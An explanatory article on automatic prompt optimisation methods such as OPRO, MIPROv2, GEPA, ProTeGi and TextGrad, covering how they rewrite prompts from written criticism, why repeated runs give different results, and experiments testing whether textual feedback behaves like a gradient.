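# Prompt optimisation with textual gradients, and why repeated runs give different results

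## What automatic prompt optimisation does and what can vary between runs

Automatic prompt optimisation uses a computer program to find instructions that make a language model do better at a given task. A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers usually put standing instructions, called the system prompt, before whatever the user types. A bank's system prompt might tell the model to sort customer messages into a fixed list of topics, reply only with the topic's name, and choose the more specific topic when two fit. Optimisation changes only this text and leaves the model's weights, the numbers set during training, unchanged.

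Prompts can become much longer during optimisation. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) started with a one-line prompt for a component that writes search queries: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." They ended with about a page of advice on what such a query should look for, including a warning against merely paraphrasing the user's question.

### Why wording changes accuracy

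A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it, including the system prompt. Rewording the system prompt therefore shifts the probabilities throughout the answer, and can change whether the model works through a problem or gives a result immediately.

Early measurements made the effect of small changes in a prompt look very large. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested near-identical phrases with Google's PaLM 2-L on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The model got 71.8% right with "Let's think step by step." and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together." Its score was 49.4% with a sentence that merges the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an older finding of gaps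 of up to 76 points between formats that had the same meaning but differed in details such as separators and spacing.

Larger and better-trained models are less sensitive to prompt wording. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity falls as models in a series get bigger, and that almost all instruction-tuned models are less sensitive than their base models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), frontier models kept 97–99% accuracy on the US law-school admission test whether they got no prompt, an expert persona or a constrained format. This is evidence against the idea that wording always matters, but a model at 98% has almost no room to improve, and exam questions make clear what kind of answer is expected.

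In other settings, wording still changes scores. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) measured 29 models' accuracy on GSM8K both when the prompt asked for only the answer and when the set-up forced the model to give only the answer. The average difference between the two ranged from 6.78 to 17.79 points across four wordings of the request. Forced accuracy varied less across wordings in 28 of the 29 models, so some wordings probably leave more room for reasoning before the answer. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) restated the problems themselves. Average accuracy over eight models was 56.0% on the original problems and between 60.5% and 68.6% on the best rewrites from three families, with larger relative gains for weaker models. Free rewording helped much less.

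Agrawal and colleagues also ran their optimiser in reverse, to search for prompts that lower performance while keeping the task intact. It added trivia about honey and dolphins, and GPT-5 Mini's score fell from 76% to 10% on the 2025 problems of AIME, a US mathematics competition. Most of the replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer, so the model could probably still do the maths. This fits the view in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) that later models are still sensitive to prompts, and that this now shows up in such things as phrasing, output format and available tools. With a current model, then, optimisation probably has the best chance of improving a prompt that leaves the task or the form of the answer unclear.

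### Why people automate the search

The main alternative to rewording the prompt is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the task. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, give the usual reasons for avoiding it: it is expensive, it often needs a lot of data, and many of the best models are available only through an API, which lets customers send and receive text but doesn't give them the model's weights. That leaves changing the prompt, but finding a good one by hand takes intuition and a lot of trial and error.

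Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, designed their methods to work without access to the model's weights or internal probabilities. The methods need only a system to run, a way to score its output and some examples. According to the guide to DSPy, a Python library that includes several prompt optimisers, a simple run costs about two dollars and takes about ten minutes, though costs can range from a few cents to tens of dollars.

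Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, state the goal as maximising an average score over a set of examples. For a prompt $p$ the quantity is

$$\hat f(p)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu\big(\Phi_p(q_i),\,m_i\big)$$

where $q_i$ is an input, $\Phi_p(q_i)$ is the system's output under the prompt, $m_i$ is whatever the marking needs (a correct answer, say) and $\mu$ is the score. Agrawal and colleagues put an expectation in place of the sum: the average over all the inputs the system might meet. The user cares about that expectation, but a program can calculate only the sum over the examples it has. A lot of what goes wrong in prompt optimisation goes wrong in the gap between them.

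### The loop, and where runs can part

Most optimisers that work from criticism repeat a loop in which an executor model does the task, an evaluator model criticises its answers, and an optimiser model rewrites the prompt. One model may fill all three roles. "Optimiser" alone means the whole procedure, and a run is one execution of it, from starting prompt to final prompt.

1. Answer: the program draws a few examples, and the executor answers them under the current prompt.
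2. Score: a metric marks each answer, either against a known solution or with a model as judge.
3. Criticise: the evaluator writes down what went wrong and how the prompt should change. This written criticism is the "textual gradient" of methods such as ProTeGi and TextGrad.
4. Rewrite: the optimiser model receives the prompt with the criticism and writes one or more new versions.
5. Select: the program scores the new versions and keeps the best one if it beats the incumbent, the prompt it currently holds.

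Then the loop starts again. Some versions skip the last step and adopt every rewrite. Melcer and colleagues call this naive selection, and they call keeping the step validated selection. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), the optimiser model receives four failures at a time and writes four new prompts per round, usually for 20 rounds.

Every step can come out differently on a second run. The program may draw different examples, the executor may miss a question it got right before, and the evaluator may attribute the same mistake to a different cause. These differences may not cancel out, because each round starts from the result of the previous one. Suppose two runs start with the same prompt, but the executor gets a question about dates wrong in only one of them. The criticism in that run mentions dates, the program selects a prompt with a rule about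 dates, and the two runs are revising different prompts from then on.

### Training examples, selection set, held-out set

A careful experimenter splits the data into three sets. The evaluator reads the prompt's failures on the training set. The loop uses scores on the selection set, which many papers call the validation set, to decide which prompt to keep. The experimenter uses the held-out set only to measure how well the final prompt performs. The selection set can't also be used for this, because the loop chose the prompt for its high score on that set, and that score is partly due to luck.

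For HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers need several documents, Agrawal and colleagues used 150 training, 300 selection and 300 held-out examples. For AIME, they had 90 older problems to divide between training and selection, and 30 new ones for the test. Melcer and colleagues used 30 training, 50 selection and 120 held-out examples on two sets of logic and arithmetic puzzles. Most of the data for a neural network normally goes to training, but DSPy's guide suggests the opposite for prompt optimisers, with 20% for training and 80% for selection. It says that 30 examples can be useful but 300 is a better aim. A larger selection set makes sense because a few failures can be enough to produce a good rewrite, but it takes many scored answers to tell which of two similar prompts is better.

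Yang and colleagues selected prompts by their training accuracy and, by default, did not set aside separate examples for selection. They had found that training and validation accuracy rose and fell together, which supports using training accuracy to rank prompts. But it is not a fair estimate of a prompt's quality, and in their results it was often 5 to 20% higher than test accuracy.

### Temperature, seed, standard deviation and standard error

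Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each token is. If a model gives "yes" a 75% chance and "no" 25% at temperature 1, a temperature of 0.5 changes those chances to 90% and 10%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 63% and 37%. At temperature 0 the model takes the most likely token each time. Yang and colleagues used temperature 0 to score prompts and 1.0 to write new ones. When they lowered the writing temperature to 0 or 0.5, the optimiser model often repeated one instruction for tens of steps. At 1.5 and 2.0 it more often ignored the record of what had worked. Some randomness in the rewriting is therefore useful, and an optimiser without any might give repeatable results but find very little improvement. Scoring often involves chance too. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, ran GPT-4.1 Mini at temperature 1.0 throughout.

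A seed is a number that fixes the pseudo-random choices a program makes for itself, such as which examples it draws. With the same seed, the program makes the same draws. It need not fix what a remote model sends back. In DSPy's version of the optimiser MIPROv2 the seed is 9 unless the user changes it, so two runs with default settings share their seed and can still differ in the text that the models return. (There is a small trap in the code: a seed of 0 passed when the optimisation starts counts as no seed at all, and the 9 takes its place.)

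Standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. Standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The error in a prompt's measured score is called evaluation noise. For a prompt with true accuracy $a$ tested on $n$ independent questions, the standard error of the score is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. At 80% accuracy, this is 10 percentage points with 16 questions, 2.5 with 256 and 1.6 with 600.

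Comparing two prompts on the same questions reduces sampling error, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the measured difference. Hu and Tang give the standard error of such a paired comparison as $\sqrt{(q-\Delta^2)/n}$, where $q$ is the share of questions on which only one of the prompts succeeds, $\Delta$ is the true difference in accuracy, and $n$ is the number of questions. If the prompts disagree on a fifth of the questions and one is 2 points better, the standard error is about 11 points with 16 questions and 1.8 with 600. A loop that selects prompts on 16 examples therefore can't reliably detect a 2-point difference, and the differences between candidate prompts are often about that size.

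### OPRO, MIPROv2 and GEPA

OPRO, the method of Yang and colleagues, relies on the scores of earlier prompts instead of written criticism. At each step the optimiser model receives the 20 best prompts so far with their scores, in ascending order, plus three sample problems from the task, and writes eight new prompts. The program scores these, adds them to the record and repeats, for 200 steps by default. The model is meant to infer what the high-scoring prompts have in common.

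MIPROv2, the successor to a method by Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, searches over instructions and worked examples together. It first runs the system on training inputs and keeps successful attempts as candidate examples. Next, a language model drafts candidate instructions from a summary of the data and the program. A statistical model then predicts which combinations of instructions and examples will score well, and MIPROv2 tests the promising ones. By default, it tests each on 35 selection examples and runs a full evaluation every five trials. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues point out that such a search can find the best combination of the existing candidates but doesn't use the scores to improve the candidates themselves.

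GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is the closest of these methods to a textual-gradient loop. It runs a prompt on three training examples and gives a model the full record, including feedback such as error messages. The model reflects on the failures and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same three examples, GEPA scores it on the whole selection set and adds it to a pool. To choose the next prompt to rewrite, GEPA finds the top score on each selection example and discards prompts that another prompt beats or matches on every example. It then picks one of the rest at random, with odds that depend on how many examples each one leads. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore still be chosen if it solves one hard example that the others fail. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

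### Judging a prompt and judging an optimiser

People often confuse whether one run produced a better prompt with whether the optimiser usually does. A company that has just finished a run wants to know the first, while a researcher who recommends an optimiser needs to know the second.

The company is comparing two fixed prompts, so a better new prompt is worth keeping even if an erratic optimiser found it by luck. The company needs to score both prompts on the same fresh test items, and on enough of them. On HotpotQA, Agrawal and colleagues measured 38.00% for GPT-4.1 Mini with the starting prompt and 69.00% with GEPA's. Chance in the test cannot plausibly explain a 31-point gap on 300 held-out questions. The rise from 49.33% to 59.33% on AIME is much less certain because it rests on 30 problems. The researchers gave the model each problem five times, which averages out some of the chance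 in its answers but adds no new problems.

The researcher can't tell from either result how a second GEPA run would have ended. Repeated runs with the same settings produce final prompts that differ in true quality. Adding test items doesn't reduce this variation, and only more runs can measure it. Hu and Tang ran one of their loops eight times with a small Qwen model on TREC, a question-sorting task, using 16 selection examples. The average held-out gain was 13.7 points with a standard error of 2.9. Multiplying that standard error by the square root of eight gives a standard deviation of about 8 points between single runs, far more than the error of 1.5 to 2 points in their 600-item test. A single run could easily have produced a gain of 6 points or 22, and the test would have measured either quite accurately.

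Comparing two optimisers takes even more runs, because the results of both vary. Melcer and colleagues calculated that with 30 runs of each method, their test had a 79% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large. With five runs of each, the chance was 12%.

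## How TextGrad turns written criticism into a new prompt

TextGrad takes its vocabulary from the training of neural networks. To train a network, a program first puts a number on how wrong the network's output is. This number is the loss. The program then works out the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight went up slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

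$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal L$ for the loss, $\partial \mathcal L/\partial\theta$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the step size. Gradient descent repeats this step many times.

A prompt has no gradient of this kind, because a word can't change by a thousandth. Someone who uses a model through an API also can't see the calculations inside it. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) used written criticism instead of a gradient in their method ProTeGi, described in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. TextGrad's use of written criticism and the term "textual gradient" both come from ProTeGi.

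### ProTeGi

ProTeGi runs the current prompt on 64 training examples and collects the wrong answers. It sends a language model the prompt with four of these errors and asks for four reasons why the prompt could have failed on them. Each reason counts as a gradient. For each reason, another call rewrites the prompt to fix the problem, and a further call paraphrases the rewrite twice. Each group of four errors therefore produces twelve candidate prompts, made up of four rewrites and eight paraphrases. To limit computation, ProTeGi keeps eight randomly chosen candidates for each parent prompt.

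In ordinary training, the gradient points towards a higher loss, so the formula subtracts it. Pryzant and colleagues apply the same idea to prompts. The criticism describes what makes the prompt worse, and the rewrite moves the prompt's meaning in the opposite direction. The step size $\eta$ has no equivalent here, so the model that rewrites the prompt can change one word or all of them.

A rewrite can fix one fault and introduce another. In one example, the task was to spot false statements by politicians and others, and under the starting prompt the model had to answer Yes for a lie and No otherwise. The model missed a senator's false claim about small businesses, and the criticism was that the prompt left out the speaker's possible biases or agenda. The rewritten prompt mentions bias, but its instruction is to answer Yes if the statement is *true*, so a model that followed it would give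 the wrong answer whenever it judged a statement correctly. In another example, the task was to detect jailbreaks, attempts to make an AI system break its rules. After the model missed a message about child grooming, the rewritten prompt had it check only whether a message was about child grooming.

Prompts like these do little damage if the program tests them and throws them out. ProTeGi keeps four prompts after each step instead of one, a technique that computer scientists call beam search, and runs for six steps. With four parents and eight candidates from each, it has 32 prompts to compare, and scoring them all on the whole training set would cost too much. Pryzant and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" in a casino: a gambler with limited coins wants to find the machines that pay best. One of their selection rules, UCB, always tests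 next the prompt $p$ with the highest value of

$$Q_t(p)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(p)}}$$

where $Q_t(p)$ is the prompt's estimated score at round $t$, $N_t(p)$ is the number of examples it has faced so far, and $c$ sets how much the rule favours prompts with few tests (the experiments used 2). A prompt gets more tests if it has done well or if the program knows little about it.

With a budget of 50 examples per candidate, UCB reached an F1 score of 0.85 on jailbreak detection. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Spreading the same budget evenly gave 0.77. A rule that drops the worst prompt after each round has better theoretical guarantees for this kind of problem, but it reached 0.82. The difference between 0.82 and 0.85 is too small to mean much with 150 test examples and three trials.

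ProTeGi improved on the starting prompts by an average of 15.3% across four classification tasks. This figure is probably a little high, because Pryzant and colleagues report the best score among the four prompts in the final beam, which apparently means they used the test data to choose the best prompt. Test scores peaked after about three steps, then levelled off or fell.

Pryzant and colleagues also measured how much results varied between runs, which few early papers did. They repeated the procedure 12 times on each task and deliberately used only six examples per candidate, which makes the scores noisy. The standard error of ProTeGi's average accuracy was between 0.3 and 0.6 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1 to 2 points between single runs. On jailbreak detection, ProTeGi averaged 81% and a search that only paraphrased the prompt averaged 76%, a difference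 well beyond chance. On hate speech, ProTeGi averaged 95% and the paraphrasing search averaged 94%.

### The computation graph

ProTeGi improves one prompt for one model. Many systems use several calls in a row: one model writes a search query, a search engine returns documents, and another model answers from them. If the final answer is wrong, the system needs a way to identify which piece of text to change. Neural networks with many layers pose the same problem, and backpropagation solves it by starting from the loss and working back through the network layer by layer. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) applies the same procedure to text. *Nature* published a later version in 2025. Its software library copies the commands of PyTorch, a popular library for training neural networks.

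TextGrad first records a computation graph, a map of which texts went into producing which others. Each text is a variable, and an arrow runs from each input to the output it helped to produce. The simplest example has two model calls:

$$\text{Prediction}=\text{LLM}(\text{Prompt}+\text{Question})$$

$$\text{Evaluation}=\text{LLM}(\text{Instruction}+\text{Prediction})$$

The plus sign joins two texts end to end, and $\text{LLM}(x)$ is a language model's reply to the text $x$. The executor writes the prediction, and another call evaluates it according to an instruction. Running these calls in order is the forward pass. The evaluation takes the place of the loss, but it can be a paragraph of comments instead of a number. It can also come from something other than a language model, such as a chemistry simulator, a set of software tests or a program that compares the answer with the known solution.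 The user marks which variables may change, in this case the prompt but not the question.

### Sending criticism backwards

In a neural network, backpropagation relies on the chain rule. If $y=3x$ and $\mathcal L=2y$, a small increase in $x$ raises $y$ three times as much and $\mathcal L$ six times as much, so the gradient for $x$ is $2\times3=6$. TextGrad writes its own backward pass in the same notation:

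$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Evaluation}}{\partial\,\text{Prediction}}=\nabla_{\text{LLM}}(\text{Prediction},\ \text{Evaluation})$$

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Evaluation}}{\partial\,\text{Prompt}}=\nabla_{\text{LLM}}\Big(\text{Prompt},\ \text{Prediction},\ \frac{\partial\,\text{Evaluation}}{\partial\,\text{Prediction}}\Big)$$

The fractions on the left are text, not numbers. $\partial\,\text{Evaluation}/\partial\,\text{Prediction}$ is advice on how the answer should change to get a better evaluation, and $\partial\,\text{Evaluation}/\partial\,\text{Prompt}$ is advice on how the prompt should change to produce such an answer. The gradient operator, $\nabla_{\text{LLM}}$, is a model call with a fixed template. To get advice on the prompt, the program fills the template with the prompt, the conversation it led to and the criticism of the answer, and has the model suggest how to improve the prompt.

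Yuksekgonul and colleagues also write the second line as a composition of two derivatives, following the chain rule. But TextGrad never computes a separate derivative of the prediction with respect to the prompt, the counterpart of the 3 in the example above. Instead, a language model reads all three texts and writes the advice in a single call. The notation therefore describes the order of the calls and doesn't establish whether the advice behaves like a gradient, which Melcer and colleagues have tested.

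The standing instructions for this call tell the model to criticise the text and leave rewriting to the optimiser model. They also tell it to assume that the text will be used again in similar situations, and to give no feedback if the text already works well. TextGrad uses the same instructions whether the text is a prompt, a computer program or a molecular formula. Users can steer the process with role descriptions, the short labels they give to variables. With the label "final numerical answer", the optimiser model cuts an answer down to a number, but if the label mentions the reasoning, it keeps the reasoning. All these instructions are themselves hand-written prompts, and Xu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *metaTextGrad*, later built a system to improve the optimisers automatically.

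An example in the appendix to *TextGrad* shows how a mistake can pass backwards through the calls. The executor had correctly counted eight animals, and a short program was to check the answer by comparing text. The evaluator should have had no criticism, but it recommended a shorter answer so that the checking program would run faster. The next call received this advice as its objective, with a request to explain how the system prompt could serve it better, so the prompt could change for a reason unrelated to accuracy.

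In a larger system one text can feed into several others. The general rule is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial v}=\bigcup_{w\,\in\,\text{SuccessorsOf}(v)}\nabla_f\Big(v,\ w,\ \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial w}\Big)$$

where $v$ is the text to improve, each $w$ is a text that $v$ directly helped to produce, $f$ is whatever produced $w$ (usually a model call), and $\partial\mathcal L/\partial w$ is the criticism that $w$ has already received. The sign $\bigcup$ means that TextGrad collects all the results. Suppose a news site uses one style guide in the calls that write its headlines and its summaries. The guide then receives one set of comments by way of the headline and another by way of the summary. TextGrad starts at the final evaluation and works backwards, so that the criticism of every $w$ is ready before the program needs it for $v$. A graph with $n$ arrows needs at most $n$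 criticism calls.

### The update, and one complete iteration

Once the criticism has reached the prompt, a last call rewrites it:

$$v_{\text{new}}=\text{TGD.step}\Big(v,\ \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial v}\Big)$$

In Textual Gradient Descent (TGD), the optimiser model receives the current text, the text's role, the conversations in which it appeared and the criticism. The model returns a new version between two markers, and the program replaces the old text with whatever is between them. Numerical gradient descent subtracts the gradient, but TGD has no minus sign because the criticism already describes how to improve the text. The model's instructions include a warning: "The feedback may be noisy, identify what is important and what is correct."

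TextGrad's documentation has an example iteration that uses two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the executor, and GPT-4o writes the criticism and the rewrite. The question is how many vegetables are in a list of three heads of broccoli, two garlics, two stalks of celery, and one each of potato, carrot and yam.

1. Answer: the starting prompt is "You are a concise LLM. Think step by step." GPT-3.5 Turbo repeats the list with the right quantities and gives a total of seven. The correct total is ten.
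2. Score: a program compares the two numbers and returns 0.
3. Criticism of the answer: the evaluator explains what the answer needs. The documentation omits this text, but it might read: "The quantities are right, but they do not add up to seven. Write out the sum."
4. Criticism of the prompt: GPT-4o recommends that the prompt should encourage the model to show the addition, since this makes the total easier to check.
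5. Rewrite: the new prompt keeps the two original sentences and adds several instructions. The model is to count each item separately, explain the calculation, check the total, and go back over the list if something doesn't match.

With the new prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo lists the six quantities one under another, adds them and gets ten. The advice fits the mistake, because the model had read the list correctly and got only the total wrong. But the prompt now has several new rules based on one error, and the model has to be concise, explain its calculations and review its steps. A correct answer to the same question doesn't show whether these rules help with other questions.

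### Minibatches, momentum and constraints

To avoid relying on one example, TextGrad can process a small group of them, a minibatch, before each rewrite. In numerical training the program adds up the gradients from the examples, and opposite ones cancel out. TextGrad's version of addition puts the criticisms one after another:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{sum}(\mathcal L_1,\dots,\mathcal L_N)}{\partial x}=\text{“}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L_1}{\partial x}\ \text{(new line)}\ \dots\ \text{(new line)}\ \frac{\partial \mathcal L_N}{\partial x}\,\text{”}$$

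Here $\mathcal L_1$ to $\mathcal L_N$ are the evaluations of the $N$ examples, and $x$ is the prompt they share. If one criticism is that answers should be shorter and another is that they should include more explanation, the optimiser model receives both and has to reconcile them somehow. A larger minibatch therefore gives the optimiser model more text to process, but it doesn't average out the noise the way numerical addition does.

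In numerical training, momentum smooths the path of the weights by updating them with a running total of gradients, $m_t=\beta m_{t-1}+g_t$, where $g_t$ is the latest gradient and $\beta$ (below 1) makes older gradients count for less. TextGrad's momentum adds earlier versions of the prompt, unweighted, to the text that the optimiser model reads, and the model may or may not use them. A "window" sets how many versions are included. In a comparison of 12-iteration runs, *REVOLVE* (2024) used a window of 12, enough to cover the whole history. A separate setting, gradient memory, stores past criticisms instead of past prompts. Momentum and gradient memory are both off by default, so in a standard run nothing in the optimiser model's input shows that it is undoing a change it made two rounds earlier. Several later methods try to use this history better.

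Constraints are plain-language rules that the program appends to the rewriting call, such as a requirement that an answer end with a line in a given format. Without them, an otherwise good rewrite can lead to answers that the marking program can't read. According to Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the optimiser model usually follows simple constraints, but less reliably when there are many. Users can also supply examples of good text.

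According to its documentation, TextGrad calls OpenAI's models at temperature 0 by default. ProTeGi used temperature 1.0 for everything except classification, to produce varied criticisms and rewrites. TextGrad follows a single line of rewrites and depends more on which examples it happens to draw. Its class for calling the models also caches replies. If someone repeats a run on the same computer to measure variation without first clearing the cache, identical calls may return the stored text.

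### Improving a prompt or a single answer

TextGrad can also improve an answer directly, instead of the prompt that produced it. In an example from the documentation, the question is how long 30 shirts take to dry in the sun if 25 shirts take an hour. GPT-4o's first answer was 1.2 hours. The evaluator's criticism was that drying time does not grow with the number of shirts, and the rewrite corrected the answer to one hour. The evaluator used only the question and that first answer, so nobody had to supply the solution.

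Optimising a single answer is an easier goal than optimising a prompt. A correction to the shirt problem has to work only for that problem, while a prompt has to work on questions that weren't used to make it. Noise also has wider effects in prompt optimisation, because an unlucky change to a prompt affects every later reply instead of spoiling one answer.

The optimiser model can sometimes correct the evaluator's mistakes too. In another of the documentation's examples, GPT-4o reviewed a faulty solution to $3x^2-7x+2=0$ and reported three errors. One wasn't an error. GPT-4o said that a denominator should be $2a$ instead of 6, but $2a$ is 6 in this equation. The rewrite kept the 6 and reached the correct solutions, 2 and 1/3. A better text is therefore not proof of good criticism, because a strong optimiser model may have solved the problem itself.

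The published results for single answers are also ambiguous. On 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 51% with one answer per question and 55% with TextGrad, a difference of about eight questions. TextGrad revised each answer three times and then took a majority vote among the versions. Voting can raise accuracy without any criticism, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the criticism. On 39 hard programming problems, TextGrad solved 36% and Reflexion, an earlier method that also lets a model reflect on failed tests, solved 31%. The difference is about two problems, though Yuksekgonul and colleagues averaged the results over five seeds.

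### The original prompt experiment

In their prompt experiments, Yuksekgonul and colleagues wanted to make a cheap model perform more like an expensive one. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the questions, and GPT-4o wrote the criticisms and the new prompts. Both models are now long out of date, so the results are of historical interest. The three tasks were Object Counting, which has questions like the one about vegetables; Word Sorting, which asks for words in alphabetical order; and GSM8K, a set of maths problems.

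Each run had 12 iterations, and each iteration used three training examples. After every iteration, the program scored the new prompt on the selection set and adopted it only if it scored higher than the previous one. The short sample program in the paper leaves out this check and adopts every rewrite.

| Task | Starting prompt | DSPy, eight worked examples | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | 77.8% | 84.9% | 91.9% |
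| Word Sorting | 76.7% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| GSM8K | 72.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

The starting prompts already told the model to think step by step. DSPy's optimiser added worked examples without changing the instructions, while TextGrad changed only the instructions. Combining the two changes gave 82.1% accuracy on GSM8K, only a point more than either alone.

The final prompt for Object Counting tells the model to list each item with its quantity before adding up. This specific procedure fits the task and probably explains much of the gain. The final prompt for GSM8K has more general advice, such as restating the problem, explaining each calculation and checking the steps.

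A run draws its 36 training examples at random with replacement. Object Counting has 50 training questions, so a run uses about 26 different ones on average. If the executor gets 77.8% right, it makes about eight errors in 36 attempts, and 47% of the minibatches of three contain no error. Errors become rarer as the prompt improves. The new rules in the final prompt may therefore come from a handful of mistakes, and another run would probably include different mistakes.

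Most of the model calls are used to score prompts on the selection set. For each training example, the program needs one answer and up to two criticisms, one of the answer and one of the prompt. Twelve iterations therefore take 36 answers, up to 72 criticisms and 12 rewrites. The program also has to score the starting prompt and the 12 new ones on the selection set, which has 100 questions for Object Counting and Word Sorting and 300 for GSM8K. Word Sorting also needs GPT-4o to mark every answer. The totals below exclude the final test.

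| Task | Answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Criticisms and rewrites by GPT-4o | Marking by GPT-4o | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | 1,336 | 84 | 0 | 1,420 |
| Word Sorting | 1,336 | 84 | 1,336 | 2,756 |
| GSM8K | 3,936 | 84 | 0 | 4,020 |

The 8.2-point accuracy gain on GSM8K, measured on 1,319 questions, is about five times its standard error, even without the added precision of a paired comparison. Object Counting and Word Sorting were tested on 100 questions each. The 14.1-point gain on Object Counting is nearly three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The 3.1-point gain on Word Sorting is only about half its standard error and could easily be chance.

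These calculations cover only the choice of test questions, not the variation between runs. The 2024 preprint gives neither the number of runs nor any measure of spread for its prompt results. One test on 100 questions can produce only whole percentages, so neither 77.8% nor 91.9% can come from a single test of that size. Yuksekgonul and colleagues may have averaged several runs or tested one final prompt several times. One question may also have been left out, since 77 and 91 right answers out of 99 round to exactly these figures. The jump from 77.8% to 91.9% could be TextGrad's typical result on this task or the result of one good run.

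Some later papers report the spread between runs. *SEPO* (2026), which presents another prompt optimiser, gives the average and standard deviation of three runs for every method and task. Three runs are still too few to estimate the spread precisely. If the results follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to more than six times that value.

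## Whether written criticism behaves like a gradient

Yuksekgonul and colleagues say they use "differentiation and gradients as a metaphor for textual feedback from LLMs". Numerical training is steady because gradients have specific mathematical properties, so the repeatability of textual optimisation depends heavily on how far the metaphor holds.

### What a numerical gradient guarantees

Take a network with weights $\theta$, a smooth loss $\mathcal L$ and a gradient $g$. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights,

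$$\mathcal L(\theta+\delta)\approx\mathcal L(\theta)+g\cdot\delta$$

The loss rises fastest in the direction of $g$, and the length of $g$, written $\lVert g\rVert$, is the rate at which it rises. Moving the weights a short way in the opposite direction, with $\delta=-\eta g$, gives

$$\mathcal L(\theta-\eta g)\approx\mathcal L(\theta)-\eta\lVert g\rVert^2$$

Since $\lVert g\rVert^2$ is positive unless the gradient is zero, a small enough step lowers the loss whenever the gradient is nonzero. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the weights stop moving. The chain rule is exact, so a program can calculate how a weight in the first layer affects the loss many layers later. A gradient from a random minibatch is noisy, but its average over all possible minibatches is the gradient for the whole training set. Larger minibatches therefore give gradients closer to the full one.

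Written criticism has something like a direction, since "show the addition" suggests some edits and not others. But it has no magnitude, so a program can't calculate that one fault matters twice as much as another. Even a tiny edit can do harm, because adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction. Criticism also rarely drops to zero, because a model that has to criticise usually criticises even correct answers, which can make a good prompt worse.

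Criticism could still act like a gradient in practice if it usually pointed towards better prompts and stayed accurate as it passed from call to call. Melcer and colleagues call this the gradient hypothesis.

### Fewer calls and wrong answers

To test the hypothesis, Melcer and colleagues damaged the loop in ways that would ruin numerical training. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, for every role. The datasets were GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), Web of Lies (puzzles about who is telling the truth) and Multistep Arithmetic (problems with invented operators). Each run had ten rounds, with three training examples per round. The researchers did 30 runs of each setting in which the loop adopted every rewrite. For settings with selection, where the loop writes and scores three new prompts per round, they did only five runs each because these use many more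 tokens. Even so, the experiments cost about $42,500.

The researchers compared the three calls of the gradient structure (two for criticism, one for the rewrite) with a single call that reads the marked answers and writes a new prompt directly. The three-call version did significantly better in only one of six comparisons, on Web of Lies without selection (p = 0.0037). On Multistep Arithmetic without selection, the single call may have been better, but the p-value was 0.030 and the researchers required 0.025 because they made two comparisons on each dataset.

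They then put wrong answers into the feedback. On GPQA, the program presented the next option in the list as the correct one. On Web of Lies it made up a random answer, and on Multistep Arithmetic it added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the true result. Each question kept the same wrong answer throughout. Numerical training would push a network towards these answers, but none of the 12 comparisons showed a significant loss (the smallest p-value was 0.198).

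Leaving the answers out did more harm than giving wrong ones, though only on Web of Lies without selection (p = 0.0022 with one call and p < 0.0001 with three). A wrong answer still shows what a complete answer looks like, and it usually differs from what the executor wrote. Without any answer, Claude has to judge puzzles that it couldn't solve, and may well accept "unknown" as a reasonable conclusion.

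Longer runs didn't behave like numerical training either. After 100 rounds (ten passes through the training examples), training accuracy was about the same as after ten rounds. This is weak evidence on its own, because a numerical model with few weights may also be unable to memorise its data. But the loop also failed to reproduce wrong answers when the feedback contained them. On GPQA, those answers followed a one-sentence rule (pick the option after the correct one), which the loop didn't find.

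A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that two settings are equally good. The wrong-answer tests had a 79% chance of detecting a large loss with 30 runs per setting but only 12% with five, so the five-run comparisons are almost uninformative individually. Even with 30 runs, the chance of detecting a loss of half a standard deviation was only about 36%. The p-values are more informative together. If wrong answers made no difference, p-values from this kind of test should average 0.5, and the 12 values average 0.50. A moderate loss on all three datasets would probably have pulled the average well below that, but a loss on just one could have gone unnoticed.

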